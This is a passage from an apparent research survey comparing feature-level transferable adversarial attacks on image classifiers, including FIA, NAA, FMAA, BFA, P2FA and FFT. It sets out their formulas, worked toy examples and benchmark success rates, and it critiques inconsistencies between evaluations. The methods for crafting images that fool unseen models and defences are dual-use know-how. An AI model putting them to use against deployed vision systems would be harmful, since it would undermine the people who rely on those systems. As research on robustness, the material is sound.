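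An attacker could recompute the weights with far fewer gradients. With three copies per step instead of 30, the attack would need 40 gradients, exactly FIA's total, and with $\lambda=1$ its final map would still average 30 masked gradients. The first few steps would rely on noisy maps, though. Refreshing a full map every five steps would take 70 gradients. *SMP-Attack* also uses between one and ten maps, because it replaces the single run with stages that move from a low layer to an intermediate one, and each layer needs its own map.

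A run with three copies per step would also show whether recent gradients are better than old ones for the same amount of computation. FMAA's ablations vary $\lambda$, the layer and the masking, but keep 30 copies throughout. FIA's gains levelled off at 30 to 40 copies of the clean image, so using 300 probably wouldn't close the gap with FMAA. If so, FMAA benefits from taking gradients at different images along the attack, not just from taking more of them. This is consistent with both the stale-weight explanation and the simpler idea that varied images give a better average.

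### Features that other networks are supposed to use

In *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later took weights from perturbed images for a different reason. They try to separate features that only the surrogate relies on from features that other networks use too. The first are white-box features, because the attacker can read the surrogate's parameters, and the second are black-box features. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues calls the method the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) and ranks it first among the attacks with altered objectives.

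As the benchmark describes it, BFA computes its weights from the intermediate images of I-FGM, an iterative gradient attack on the surrogate. The weights are meant to play down white-box features and emphasize black-box ones. In their simplest form, such weights would be a sum of gradients over the intermediate images $z_1,\dots,z_K$:

$$w\propto\sum_{m=1}^{K}\frac{\partial\, l(z_m,y)}{\partial f_k(z_m)} .$$

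This sketches the idea and is not BFA's published formula. It resembles DANAA, which also collects gradients along an adversarial path, though DANAA's path is mostly noise. It would take little compute if the attacker ran the preliminary attack only once. A single backward pass from the logit gives the gradients for both the feature map and the pixels, so an attack that follows the logit could produce its intermediate images and its weights with the same $K$ passes. The $T$ image steps would bring the total to $K+T$ passes, as for FIA.

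#### Separating the positive and negative factors

BFA also changes FIA's loss to distinguish positive from negative factors. FIA's loss already pushes the two groups in opposite directions, so a distinction that makes a difference has to treat them unequally in some other way. A simple version, again only an illustration, would be

$$\sum_{w_j f_{k,j}\ge 0} w_j f_{k,j}(x^{adv})+\gamma\sum_{w_j f_{k,j}<0} w_j f_{k,j}(x^{adv}),$$

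which reduces to FIA's loss at $\gamma=1$. The NAA paper tested a factor of this kind with its own weights and found that 1 worked best. That result is a reason to doubt that unequal treatment helps in general, but it needn't carry over. Gradients from images that have already lost some of their support for the correct label may contain a different mix of positive and negative entries, and the best balance could shift with it.

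Wang and colleagues credit BFA's high ranking to the separation, which they say suppresses features specific to the surrogate and amplifies transferable ones. Their benchmark compares only complete attacks, so it can't support that explanation over others. BFA differs from FIA in both its weights and its loss, and either change might account for most of the gain. Testing BFA's weights with FIA's loss, and FIA's weights with BFA's loss, would show which one matters.

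#### What makes a feature "black-box"

The attacker never sees the other networks, so it can only infer from the surrogate's behaviour that a feature is black-box. The most plausible argument for this inference is based on how iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate. They exploit whatever the surrogate is most sensitive to, and they transfer poorly because much of that is peculiar to the surrogate. Partway through the attack, the features it exploits have lost their influence. The features that still support the label should then be the ones that a surrogate-specific attack doesn't easily reach, and other networks may share them.

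The feature inversions in the FDA paper indirectly support the premise, since many features survived a strong attack on the output and a second attack could still disturb them.

The inference from "survives the attack" to "other networks use it" is much weaker. In the earlier example of $l=\max(a,b)$, the first neuron could be a quirk of the surrogate and the second could respond to the object. As the preliminary attack lowers $a$ below $b$, the gradient moves from the first neuron to the second, so weights from the intermediate images correctly favour the neuron that responds to the object. If the two roles are swapped, every activation and gradient in the surrogate stays the same, but the weights now move towards the quirk. No calculation on the surrogate can distinguish these cases without an assumption about which features networks tend to lose first.

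Liu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on BFA, start from the premise that different networks share critical features. Even if true, this premise doesn't identify which features are shared, so evidence that particular features are shared would have to come from other networks. One test would be to split the surrogate's features into the two groups that BFA's weights imply, disturb each group by the same amount, and compare how often the resulting images fool the targets. Another would be to replace the intermediate images with images that carry random noise of the same size. If the random images gave equally good weights, the preliminary attack would be serving only as a source of varied images to average over, and BFA's success would be little evidence about black-box features.

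## Changes to the perturbed features, the layer and the target class

NAA and FMAA change how the attacker computes the weights, and BFA changes the loss as well. Other attacks keep importance weights but use them differently. The Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA) of Liu and colleagues applies the weights directly to the feature map, then looks for an image that produces the altered map. The Multi-Feature Attention Attack (MFAA), by Zheng, Ke and others, applies the weights across several layers. Feature space fine-tuning (FFT) uses target-class features to push the image towards a label the attacker chooses.

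### Perturbing the features first

P2FA starts from an observation about the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its gradient with respect to the feature map is the weight map $w$, whatever the current features are. If the attacker could change the neurons directly, $T$ steps of size $\eta$ would lead to

$$f_k(x)-\eta w-\dots-\eta w=f_k(x)-T\eta\, w,$$

and a single step of size $T\eta$ would get there too. In practice the attacker can change only the pixels, so the steps do differ from one another, but they all try to move the features in the direction $-w$. This is what Liu and colleagues mean when they equate many pixel steps with one feature step. The objection fits FIA and NAA better than FMAA, which updates its weights.

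P2FA perturbs the feature map several times under the guidance of importance weights, and inverts the result to pixels only at the end. A minimal version (a sketch, not the published algorithm) starts from $z_0=f_k(x)$ and repeats

$$z_{m+1}=z_m-\eta\, w_m ,$$

where $w_m$ is the weight map at the altered features $z_m$. To compute it, the attacker feeds $z_m$ into the layers after $k$ and takes the gradient of the correct label's logit. Repetition helps only if the weights change between steps. In the earlier example of $l=\max(a,b)$ they do. FMAA picks up the same change, but only after altering the image.

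FIA's masks are harder to use when the attack works on features, because the altered map $z_m$ doesn't come from an image and so there are no pixels to delete. The attacker could mask neurons instead, or use the raw gradient and accept any peculiarities of the surrogate model in it.

#### From features back to pixels

Ganeshan and colleagues used feature inversion to see what an attack had left intact. In P2FA, the inverted image is the adversarial example. In the minimal version, after $M$ feature steps, the attacker solves

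$$\min_{x^{adv}}\ \left\|f_k(x^{adv})-z_M\right\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

An exact solution rarely exists. Layer conv3_3 of VGG-16 has more than five times as many neurons as the image has pixel values, so most conceivable feature maps don't correspond to any image, and the perturbation budget rules out most of the rest. *Latent Transfer Attack* avoids this problem by searching the latent space of a generative model, which can turn every candidate into an image.

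Expanding the square shows what the inversion does. Let $W=\sum_m w_m$ be the sum of the weight maps and $d_j$ the change in neuron $j$ between the clean and adversarial images. Then

$$\left\|f_k(x^{adv})-z_M\right\|_2^2=\sum_j d_j^2+2\eta\sum_j W_j d_j+\eta^2\sum_j W_j^2 .$$

The first term is the squared distance that NRDM maximizes, but here the objective penalizes it. The middle term is FIA's loss with $W$ as the weights, up to a positive factor and an additive constant. The last term is constant. When $\eta$ is very large, the middle term dominates and the inversion becomes an ordinary weighted attack. This version of P2FA therefore sums weight maps along a path through feature space, much as FMAA sums them along the path of the image.

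The distance term can change the result considerably. Suppose an image has two pixels, $p$ and $q$, which start at 0 and can each change by at most 1. Two neurons compute $p+q$ and $p-q$, with weights 1.1 and 1. The weighted loss is $2.1p+0.1q$, which is lowest at $p=q=-1$. This lowers the first neuron by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. With $\eta=1.5$ and a single feature step, the inversion's target is a decrease of 1.65 in the first neuron and 1.5 in the second. The closest achievable point is $p=-1$ and $q=-0.075$, which lowers them by 1.075 and 0.925. Because of a small difference in weights, minimizing the weighted loss lowers only one neuron, while the inversion lowers both by similar amounts. Lowering both seems safer if the surrogate's weights are only roughly right for the target model.

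The minimal version would also take little compute. Feature steps run only through the layers after $k$, and inversion steps only through the layers up to $k$, so ten of each would take about as much compute as ten full passes. FIA needs 40 gradients and FMAA needs 310. The minimal version would take more compute if the attacker averaged 30 gradients at every feature step, or if the inversion needed many steps to approach its target.

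An ablation that used the summed weights $W$ in FIA's loss would test the repeated weighting without the inversion. A second would test the inversion alone by taking one feature step with FIA's own weights and then inverting. If the first matched P2FA's success rate, P2FA would be mainly another way of computing weights.

#### A robust ResNet-50

P2FA comes second to BFA among the altered objectives in the 2026 benchmark, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a less favourable result. It covers seven attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, one standard and one robust. These are three of them, with success rates in percent:

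| Attack | Standard to standard | Standard to robust | Robust to standard | Robust to robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 32.2 |
| BFA | 99.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| P2FA | 94.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out that attacks don't necessarily transfer between networks with the same architecture. None of the seven attacks fooled the robust network more than 2.2% of the time with adversarial images made on the standard network, so P2FA's 0.6% isn't a weakness specific to that attack.

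The last column is a bigger problem for P2FA. Even with the robust network's parameters, it succeeded on only 2.0% of the images, the lowest rate of the seven, while PGD, which attacks the output, reached 32.2%. Possibly the robust network's features barely change within the budget, so the inversion never gets near the altered map, or the features do change but the later layers still recover the correct label. Measuring the remaining distance to $z_M$ would help distinguish these explanations.

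### Weights for several layers

MFAA uses several layers instead of one. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack aggregates gradients recursively from deeper to shallower layers, builds guidance maps from them, and repeatedly disturbs the combined attention.

Passing a gradient from a deep layer to a shallow one is nothing new in itself, since backpropagation does it anyway. Let $B$ be the matrix of derivatives of the deep features with respect to the shallow ones. If every path to the output runs through the deep layer, the chain rule gives

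$$\Delta_{\text{shallow}}=B^{\top}\Delta_{\text{deep}} .$$

The recursion can add something only if the attacker changes the deep map before passing it on, for example by averaging it over altered copies of the image. Suppose there are $N$ copies, and $\bar\Delta_{\text{deep}}$ is the average of their deep gradients. FIA's weights for the shallow layer and a simple recursive alternative are then, up to scale,

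$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N B_i^{\top}\Delta_{\text{deep},i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N B_i^{\top}\bar\Delta_{\text{deep}} .$$

This is one way to build such maps, and MFAA may use a different one. The two expressions differ by the covariance of $B$ and the deep gradient, a kind of term that NAA assumes is zero.

With one neuron in each layer and two copies of the image, the gradients at the deep neuron might be 2 and −2, and the derivatives of the deep neuron with respect to the shallow one might be 1 and 3. FIA averages the products, which gives the shallow neuron a weight of $(2\cdot1-2\cdot3)/2=-2$. The recursive version averages the deep gradients first, so they cancel and the shallow neuron gets 0. This cancellation helps if the copies disagree because of noise specific to the surrogate, but it discards useful information if the negative effect is real.

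The recursive weights are the average gradient of the deep layer's weighted loss with respect to the shallow features, so they are larger for shallow neurons that feed the deep neurons supporting the label. Disturbing the two layers together should therefore mostly work toward the same goal.

#### What the extra layers add

A straightforward way to attack several layers is to add up their weighted losses:

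$$\sum_k \lambda_k\sum_j w_{k,j}\,f_{k,j}(x^{adv}) .$$

If the weights are raw gradients from the clean image, using extra layers adds nothing at the first step, because every layer's loss has the same pixel gradient as the logit. The layers' gradients can point in different directions only if the attacker averages the weights or the image has already changed.

When the objective is a sum over several layers, the scale of each weight map helps determine how much its layer contributes, though scale makes no difference with a single layer. If the maps are badly scaled, one layer could dominate the sum, making the attack effectively a single-layer one.

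The evidence that extra layers help is mixed. Naseer and colleagues saw no notable gain with their distance loss, while one of FMAA's best settings combined two layers of Inception-v3. *SMP-Attack* attacks its layers in stages, so the attacker doesn't have to balance their losses. Yang and colleagues report that staged optimization also substantially improves existing feature attacks, so the benefit isn't limited to their irregular patches. Some of the benefit may come from computing new weights for each stage rather than from the extra layer.

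*DMFP* (2025) combines feature significance with multiscale information and uses features that change during the attack to limit overfitting. It reports success rates 3.8% higher on normally trained models and 12.8% higher on defended ones, but the contribution of the multiscale information is hard to isolate because the method combines it with the other changes.

### Aiming for a chosen label

A targeted attack must make the model assign a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, which is much harder than causing an arbitrary mistake. The 2026 benchmark allows 300 iterations for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones, but most of its targeted success rates are still far lower.

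Suppressing the features of the correct label doesn't determine which label replaces it. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) argues that an untargeted attack can reduce attention to the correct class until attention to another class exceeds it, which changes the prediction. The new prediction is whichever class was already close. Suppose a network gives a photograph the logits 10 for boat, 7 for dock and 1 for teapot. Lowering the boat logit to 5 changes the prediction to dock, but teapot is still 6 behind dock. Another network might predict pier. Both predictions count as successes for an untargeted attack, but not for a targeted attack aimed at teapot.

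Suppression can even lower the logit of the chosen label. Let $w^y$ and $w^t$ be the weight maps for the correct label $y$ and the chosen label $t$, each computed from its own logit. Moving the features by $-s\,w^y$, with $s$ positive, changes the chosen label's logit by about

$$-s\sum_j w^t_j\,w^y_j .$$

If the two labels rely on many of the same features, the sum is positive and the logit falls, but if they share none, the logit stays about the same.

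FFT therefore works on both labels. It starts from an existing adversarial image and fine-tunes it in a middle layer, strengthening features aligned with the chosen class and suppressing those of the original class. In the notation used here, a simple loss that does this is

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ \sum_j\left(w^t_j-\beta\,w^y_j\right)f_{k,j}(x^{adv}),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the suppression counts. Starting from an adversarial image makes sense because the clean image may contain hardly any features of the chosen class. Gradients measured there might say little about which neurons matter once the image begins to resemble that class.

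A made-up case with a cat as the original label and a dog as the chosen one shows how the two parts combine. Let the weights for fur, whiskers and floppy ears be 0.6, 0.8 and 0 for the cat, and 0.6, 0 and 0.8 for the dog. By the linear approximation, moving the features a distance of 1 has these effects:

| Direction | Change in cat logit | Change in dog logit | Reduction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
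| Suppress cat features | −1.00 | −0.36 | 0.64 |
| Strengthen dog features | +0.36 | +1.00 | 0.64 |
| Both, with $\beta=1$ | −0.57 | +0.57 | 1.13 |

Combining them puts no weight on fur, because fur supports both labels equally, and closes the gap between the labels almost twice as fast. But the dog logit must also exceed the logits of all other classes, and strengthening the dog features alone raises it the most. A value of $\beta$ between 0 and 1 balances closing the gap against raising the dog logit.

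#### The gains so far

The benchmark compares FFT with other attacks but doesn't show results with and without FFT's fine-tuning step. The rates below give the percentage of images that received the chosen label. The last column is the average rate over the seven undefended target models, excluding the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Average of seven targets |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 57.2 | 14.6 |
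| FFT | 97.3 | 9.2 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| BFA | 24.8 | 3.7 |

Logit maximizes the chosen label's logit. In Wang and colleagues' results, FFT does far better than Logit on the surrogate but worse on all seven target models, which is the usual pattern of overfitting. These results don't support their claim that FFT improves on standard logit-based objectives. The Logit run may also have been weak, since several other targeted attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time, and a stronger run could well have widened Logit's lead on the target models.

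BFA rarely produces the chosen label even on the surrogate. That fits the argument about suppression, but the result also depends on how the benchmark adapted BFA to a task it wasn't designed for.

Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) has by far the best results in the table, without using importance weights. During the attack, it randomly mixes the adversarial image's features with those of clean images, which makes it harder for the perturbation to rely on one exact state of the surrogate. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) extends this by adding learned, attack-specific perturbations to the features. Wang and colleagues conclude that manipulating intermediate features consistently beats manipulating logits in targeted attacks. CFM's results support this, but FFT's don't, so manipulating a hidden layer evidently doesn't guarantee better results.

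*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) builds on FFT's fine-tuning by averaging the images produced along the way instead of keeping only the last one. Zeng, Cui and colleagues observe that the image tends to oscillate around the edge of a flat region of the loss surface during fine-tuning, so averaging should bring the result closer to the middle. The average stays within the perturbation budget because every image in it does. They report better targeted transfer than existing fine-tuning schemes when they add the method to several attacks.

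In *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) apply feature importance to detectors that classify images as real or AI-generated rather than by object class. They report that the attack transfers between detectors.

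## How the methods compare under one protocol

The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026 runs all these attacks under the same conditions. The success rates in the attacks' own papers aren't directly comparable, because the papers use different surrogates, images and versions of the baselines. In the benchmark, each attack uses a ResNet-50 as surrogate and 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images at 224 by 224 pixels, with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6. The targets are three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. In this benchmark, FIA and NAA barely improve on MI-FGSM, while P2FA and BFA succeed almost twice as often as FIA.

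The table gives average success rates in percent, calculated from the benchmark's results for individual models. The last column covers all twelve targets and leaves out the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Three convolutional targets | Four transformers | Five defences | All twelve targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| FIA | 98.0 | 59.1 | 24.7 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
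| NAA | 84.7 | 52.8 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| FMAA | 98.3 | 71.1 | 38.6 | 36.4 | 45.8 |
| DANAA | 96.8 | 79.6 | 41.3 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
| RPA | 95.1 | 82.7 | 52.2 | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| P2FA | 100.0 | 93.2 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 66.8 |
| BFA | 98.4 | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 | 68.9 |

Wang and colleagues' printed averages are higher because they include the surrogate, and some don't match the individual results. For example, they report 38.6% for FIA, but the thirteen rates in its row average 41.0%. FIA leads NAA by 0.4 points with the surrogate included and trails it by 0.6 points without it, but both differences are too small to be meaningful with 1,000 images.

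FMAA, DANAA and RPA refine FIA's weights and improve on FIA. NAA also refines them but does worse than FIA on all three convolutional targets, by almost ten points on VGG-16, so the results don't fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that such refinements consistently improve on FIA. P2FA is the best of these attacks on convolutional networks and BFA is the best on transformers and defences, so the ranking also depends on the mix of targets.

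The number of gradients a method computes doesn't explain its rank within the family. With their published settings, FMAA computes 310 gradients per image and RPA computes 70, yet RPA's average is 11.5 points higher.

### Convolutional targets, transformers and defences

FIA images fool VGG-16 71.2% of the time and ViT, the original vision transformer, 12.6% of the time. An average over all targets hides this difference, so the next table gives the percentages for two targets of each kind.

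| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | HGD | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FIA | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 12.1 |
| NAA | 61.6 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 12.6 |
| RPA | 85.8 | 76.3 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 58.3 | 23.6 |
| P2FA | 97.9 | 84.0 | 43.7 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 22.2 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 73.2 | 78.0 | 26.0 |

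HGD and DiffPure both clean the image before classifying it. HGD uses a trained denoiser, and DiffPure adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model.

On ViT and PiT, FIA does slightly worse than MI-FGSM and about as well as single-step FGSM, which reaches 11.9% on ViT. FIA does better on Visformer and Swin, the other two transformers, with about 33% on each. Visformer mixes convolutions with attention, and Swin limits attention to local windows, so both resemble a ResNet more than ViT does. MI-FGSM also does better on these two, so the pattern isn't specific to feature attacks. NAA does worse than FIA on the convolutional networks but better on all four transformers.

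The gap between convolutional and transformer targets is much narrower with the better attacks. BFA averages 73.5% on the four transformers with a single convolutional surrogate. The plain ensemble attack, which uses the ResNet-50 and the three other convolutional networks together as surrogates, averages 54.4% on the same transformers. BFA's changes to the weights and the loss help transfer to transformers more than adding three convolutional surrogates does.

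With ViT as the surrogate, TGR, an attack that regularizes gradients inside a transformer, fools the CNN VGG-16 80.3% of the time but PiT, another transformer, only 61.3%. VGG-16 is an easy target, and even FGSM fools it 54.6% of the time with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Comparing VGG-16 with ViT therefore mixes the effect of architecture with the effect of one model being easier to fool.

#### What the defence scores measure

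The attacks score similarly against two of the five defences. On the adversarially trained network, every feature attack in the first table scores between 40.3% and 45.0%, and I-FGSM, which transfers badly everywhere else, scores 39.7%. Against randomized smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of the image, the feature attacks score between 28.0% and 33.2%, and I-FGSM scores 26.2%.

Errors on clean images probably account for most of these successes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 23 transfer attacks in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* and also reported clean accuracy. One of their adversarially trained networks misclassified 22.2% of clean images, 22.1% of PGD images and 25.1% of FIA images. FIA's 25.1% success rate is therefore only about three points above the network's error rate on clean images.

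BFA's gains over FIA on the benchmark's defences come mainly from HGD, where the success rate rises from 19.2% to 78.0%. Neither attack does well against DiffPure. BFA reaches 26.0% there, below the 32.3% of TIM, which smooths the gradient, although TIM's average over all twelve targets is half of BFA's. A likely reason, offered by Zhao and colleagues, is that DiffPure is built to remove fine, high-frequency noise. They found that smoother perturbations survive it.

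### A second evaluation with a different ranking

Zhao and colleagues group attacks by technique and compare them within each group under matched settings. Their main comparison uses a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16, as the benchmark does, but FIA and NAA perform far better than they do in the benchmark. DI in the table is the random resizing and padding that the benchmark calls DIM.

| Attack | Inception-v3, benchmark | Inception-v3, Zhao and colleagues | ViT, benchmark | ViT, Zhao and colleagues |
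|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 37.4 | 55.8 | 14.5 | 31.4 |
| DI | 57.1 | 69.8 | 27.5 | 36.9 |
| FIA | 40.2 | 88.4 | 12.6 | 61.8 |
| NAA | 38.2 | 85.0 | 19.5 | 55.0 |

All four attacks do better in the evaluation by Zhao and colleagues than in the benchmark, but FIA and NAA gain much more than the others. On Inception-v3, FIA leads MI-FGSM by 2.8 points in the benchmark and by 32.6 in their evaluation. The larger lead is much closer to the margins in the original papers. DI beats FIA by 17 points on the same model in the benchmark but loses to it by 19 in their evaluation.

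Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 images that their four convolutional networks all classified correctly. They ran the feature attacks for 50 iterations to make sure that these converged, and MI-FGSM for ten, having found that its success rate peaks within ten iterations and can fall afterwards. The comparison is partly fair because each attack got a suitable number of iterations, but the amount of computation differed.

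Zhao and colleagues' comparison among feature attacks is stricter, since FIA and NAA disturbed the same layer, averaged gradients over 30 images and ran for 50 iterations. FIA beat NAA on all four ordinary targets by 0.8 to 6.8 points, whereas the NAA paper had reported a lead for NAA in every pairing. With 5,000 images, the larger differences aren't sampling error. The NAA paper reported its biggest gains on the Ens3 type of adversarially trained network, which Zhao and colleagues didn't include, so those gains may still hold.

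Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, and NAA was among the attacks that gave identical results each time, because their version of NAA has no random component. NAA therefore transfers well without the added noise implied in its paper.

The same comparison supports using importance weights. The AA attack, which pulls hidden features towards those of other images without weighting them, did worse than PGD on two convolutional targets. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its plain feature loss and its lack of a cross-entropy term. The missing term can't be the whole explanation, because FIA and NAA also omit it and do best in the group.

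FIA and NAA also beat MI-FGSM on two harder targets. PubDef is a defence trained specifically against adversarial images from public models. MI-FGSM fooled it 60.8% of the time, NAA 89.2% and FIA 92.6%. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service whose architecture and training data are unknown, the rates were 61% for MI-FGSM, 73% for NAA and 74% for FIA. The Google figures come from only 100 images per attack, and any change of the top label counted as a success.

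### Looking for the cause

Something in the benchmark's setup lowers FIA's and NAA's scores. MI-FGSM's success rate is 11 points lower in the benchmark's transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 than in the FIA paper's transfer from ResNet-152 to Inception-v4, while FIA's is 41 points lower. FIA's lead over MI-FGSM therefore shrank because FIA's own score fell, not because the baseline was stronger.

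The surrogate's architecture is also an unlikely cause. Zhao and colleagues used a ResNet-50, as did Yang and colleagues in the SMP-Attack paper, and FIA transferred well in both cases. But networks with the same architecture can have different parameters. Adversarial examples made on the benchmark's ResNet-50 may transfer poorly in general, which would explain why MI-FGSM and DI also score lower there. That wouldn't explain why FIA's score drops so much more than theirs, unless that network's hidden features are particularly unhelpful.

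Image size can't fully explain the gap. The benchmark shrinks all images from 299 to 224 pixels, while Zhao and colleagues kept 299 for Inception-v3, so size could contribute to the gap on that target. But both evaluations used 224 pixels for ViT, and FIA's success rate there still differs by 49 points. Image selection can't explain the gap either, because the benchmark didn't filter out images that the targets misclassify without an attack, and any such images would raise its success rates.

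The number of steps is a more likely reason that FIA's results differ between the two evaluations. Zhao and colleagues ran FIA for 50 steps, while the benchmark ran it for ten. But the original FIA also used ten steps and transferred well, and P2FA and BFA do well with ten in the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues' FIA may have needed more steps because they reduced each attack to its core technique, which left FIA without momentum. Running the benchmark's FIA for 50 steps would show how much the number of steps matters.

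The choice of layer could have a large effect. Zhao and colleagues tested several layers and found that conv3_x, the second of the ResNet's four main stages, always worked best and that the last stage did much worse. The FIA paper also chose conv3_x for ResNet-152. Wang and colleagues give the settings of individual attacks only in their published code, so their paper doesn't show whether they used a good layer for FIA.

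The benchmark's own results are the strongest evidence of a problem with the settings or the implementation. RPA differs from FIA mainly in its masks, and it beat FIA by an average of 5.8 points in Yang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50. In the benchmark, it leads by 21 points on average and by 36 on Inception-v3. A jump this large suggests that the two runs differ in more than their targets, though larger patches could help more against some targets than others. FMAA's lead over FIA also grows, but less, from 4.7 points on ordinary targets with ResNet-152 in its own paper to 12 points on the benchmark's convolutional targets.

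Zhao and colleagues directly tested two of these explanations, the layer and the number of iterations, but only in their own setup. The evidence for or against the others comes from comparing results across papers. A more decisive test would be to run FIA's original code and the benchmark's version on the same surrogate and images, then change one setting at a time until the scores agree.

The benchmark's figures for FIA and NAA are a poor guide to how well these methods can work, and they probably exaggerate the progress made since. With the settings of Zhao and colleagues, FIA scores higher on Inception-v3 and ViT than BFA does in the benchmark. This doesn't show that FIA is the better attack, because MI-FGSM also scores about 17 points higher in that evaluation than in the benchmark. A direct comparison would require tuning both FIA and BFA well and running them on the same surrogate.

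### Attacks that don't weight features

Some competing techniques change how the attacker computes the gradient instead of weighting hidden-layer features. The benchmark tested these on the same surrogate and images, and several did better than BFA. The averages below again exclude the surrogate.

| Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformers | Defences | All twelve targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
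| MIG | 61.6 | 38.5 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| DIM | 64.8 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 45.6 |
| ILPD | 81.8 | 60.6 | 45.5 | 59.6 |
| MuMoDIG | 84.1 | 64.6 | 47.8 | 62.5 |
| BFA | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 | 68.9 |
| MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 | 60.3 | 75.7 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 90.4 |

MEF is the benchmark's best gradient-based attack. It samples points around the current image to find adversarial images in flat regions of the loss surface, where small changes to the image don't stop the attack from working. OPS, the best of the attacks that transform the input, combines transformations with random perturbations of the adversarial image. With the surrogate included, MEF averages 77.5% and OPS averages 91.2%. Both outperform BFA on all three groups of targets. On DiffPure, OPS scores 88.9% and BFA scores 26.0%.

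ILPD works on hidden features but doesn't use importance weights. It mixes the features of the clean and adversarial images to weaken the perturbation inside the network. Its average is slightly higher than RPA's because it does better on transformers, so an attack can match the mid-ranked methods in this family without estimating which neurons matter.

The results of attacks that use integrated gradients seem to depend as much on the optimizer and the details of the path as on whether the attacker measures the gradient at the pixels or at a hidden layer. MIG and MuMoDIG, which use pixels, both score higher on average than NAA, which uses a hidden layer. But TAIG, which also uses pixels, averages only 29.0%, less than MI-FGSM.

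#### Ten steps can mean ten gradients or hundreds

The benchmark fixes the number of steps, but not the number of gradients computed at each step. MI-FGSM computes one per step and FMAA computes 31. DIM in its usual form also computes one, yet its average success rate of 45.6% is about the same as FMAA's. MEF and OPS combine gradients from several points or transformed images at every step, so part of their lead may come from extra computation. The success rates alone don't show how much.

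Zhao and colleagues showed that comparing input-transformation attacks with different numbers of image copies can reverse their ranking. On transfer from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, VT, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, reached 68.6% with 20 copies, while DI reached 65.4% with one. With 20 copies, DI reached 76.5%. In their tests, DI, the oldest of the transformation attacks, beat all the later ones when every attack used the same number of copies.

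Wang and colleagues also warn against unfair comparisons. They note that several newer gradient attacks do worse than VMI-FGSM, which combines VT with momentum, and attribute this to papers choosing weak baselines. But some of those newer attacks, such as AI-FGTM, compute one gradient per step while VMI-FGSM computes many, so the benchmark's comparison is also unfair to them. The benchmark's first author, Xiaosen Wang, had helped design VT and Admix, two attacks in the benchmark, though neither ranks near the top of its category.

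The feature attacks compare better in the evaluation by Zhao and colleagues when gradients are counted. Their FIA computed 30 gradients for the weights and one for each of 50 steps, 80 in all. DI used five copies at each of 50 steps, 250 in all. DI was slightly better on VGG-19 (99.1% to 97.1%), but FIA led by 19 points on Inception-v3 and 25 on ViT. In these tests, at least, FIA transferred better to unfamiliar architectures with about a third of the gradients.

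A fairer benchmark would plot success rate against the number of gradients computed or running time. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against iterations, which would show when attacks stop too early or run for too long, but not how much computation goes into averaging many gradients at each step.

### The same budget, different images

Some attacks are easier to see than others, even when the change to every pixel is capped at 16. Zhao and colleagues compared the adversarial images with the originals and found that almost all transfer attacks are more visible than PGD, and that the more transferable ones tend to be more visible. On LPIPS, a distance based on how differently a neural network responds to two images, PGD scored 0.175, NAA 0.207, FIA 0.225 and MI-FGSM 0.290, where lower is better. FIA and NAA scored better than MI-FGSM and also transferred better.

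That result reverses under FID, which compares the network features of a whole set of altered images with those of the originals. Lower is again better, and MI-FGSM scored 47.6, NAA 109.4 and FIA 139.5. High scores are perhaps unsurprising for attacks designed to disturb features, and they may reflect how a network processes the images more than how the images look to a person.

Halving the budget matters more for the ranking. Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests with a limit of 8, and these are the success rates in percent:

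| Attack | Inception-v3, budget 16 | Inception-v3, budget 8 | ViT, budget 16 | ViT, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 55.8 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 17.3 |
| DI | 69.8 | 46.4 | 36.9 | 20.7 |
| FIA | 88.4 | 58.4 | 61.8 | 26.2 |
| NAA | 85.0 | 59.9 | 55.0 | 28.4 |

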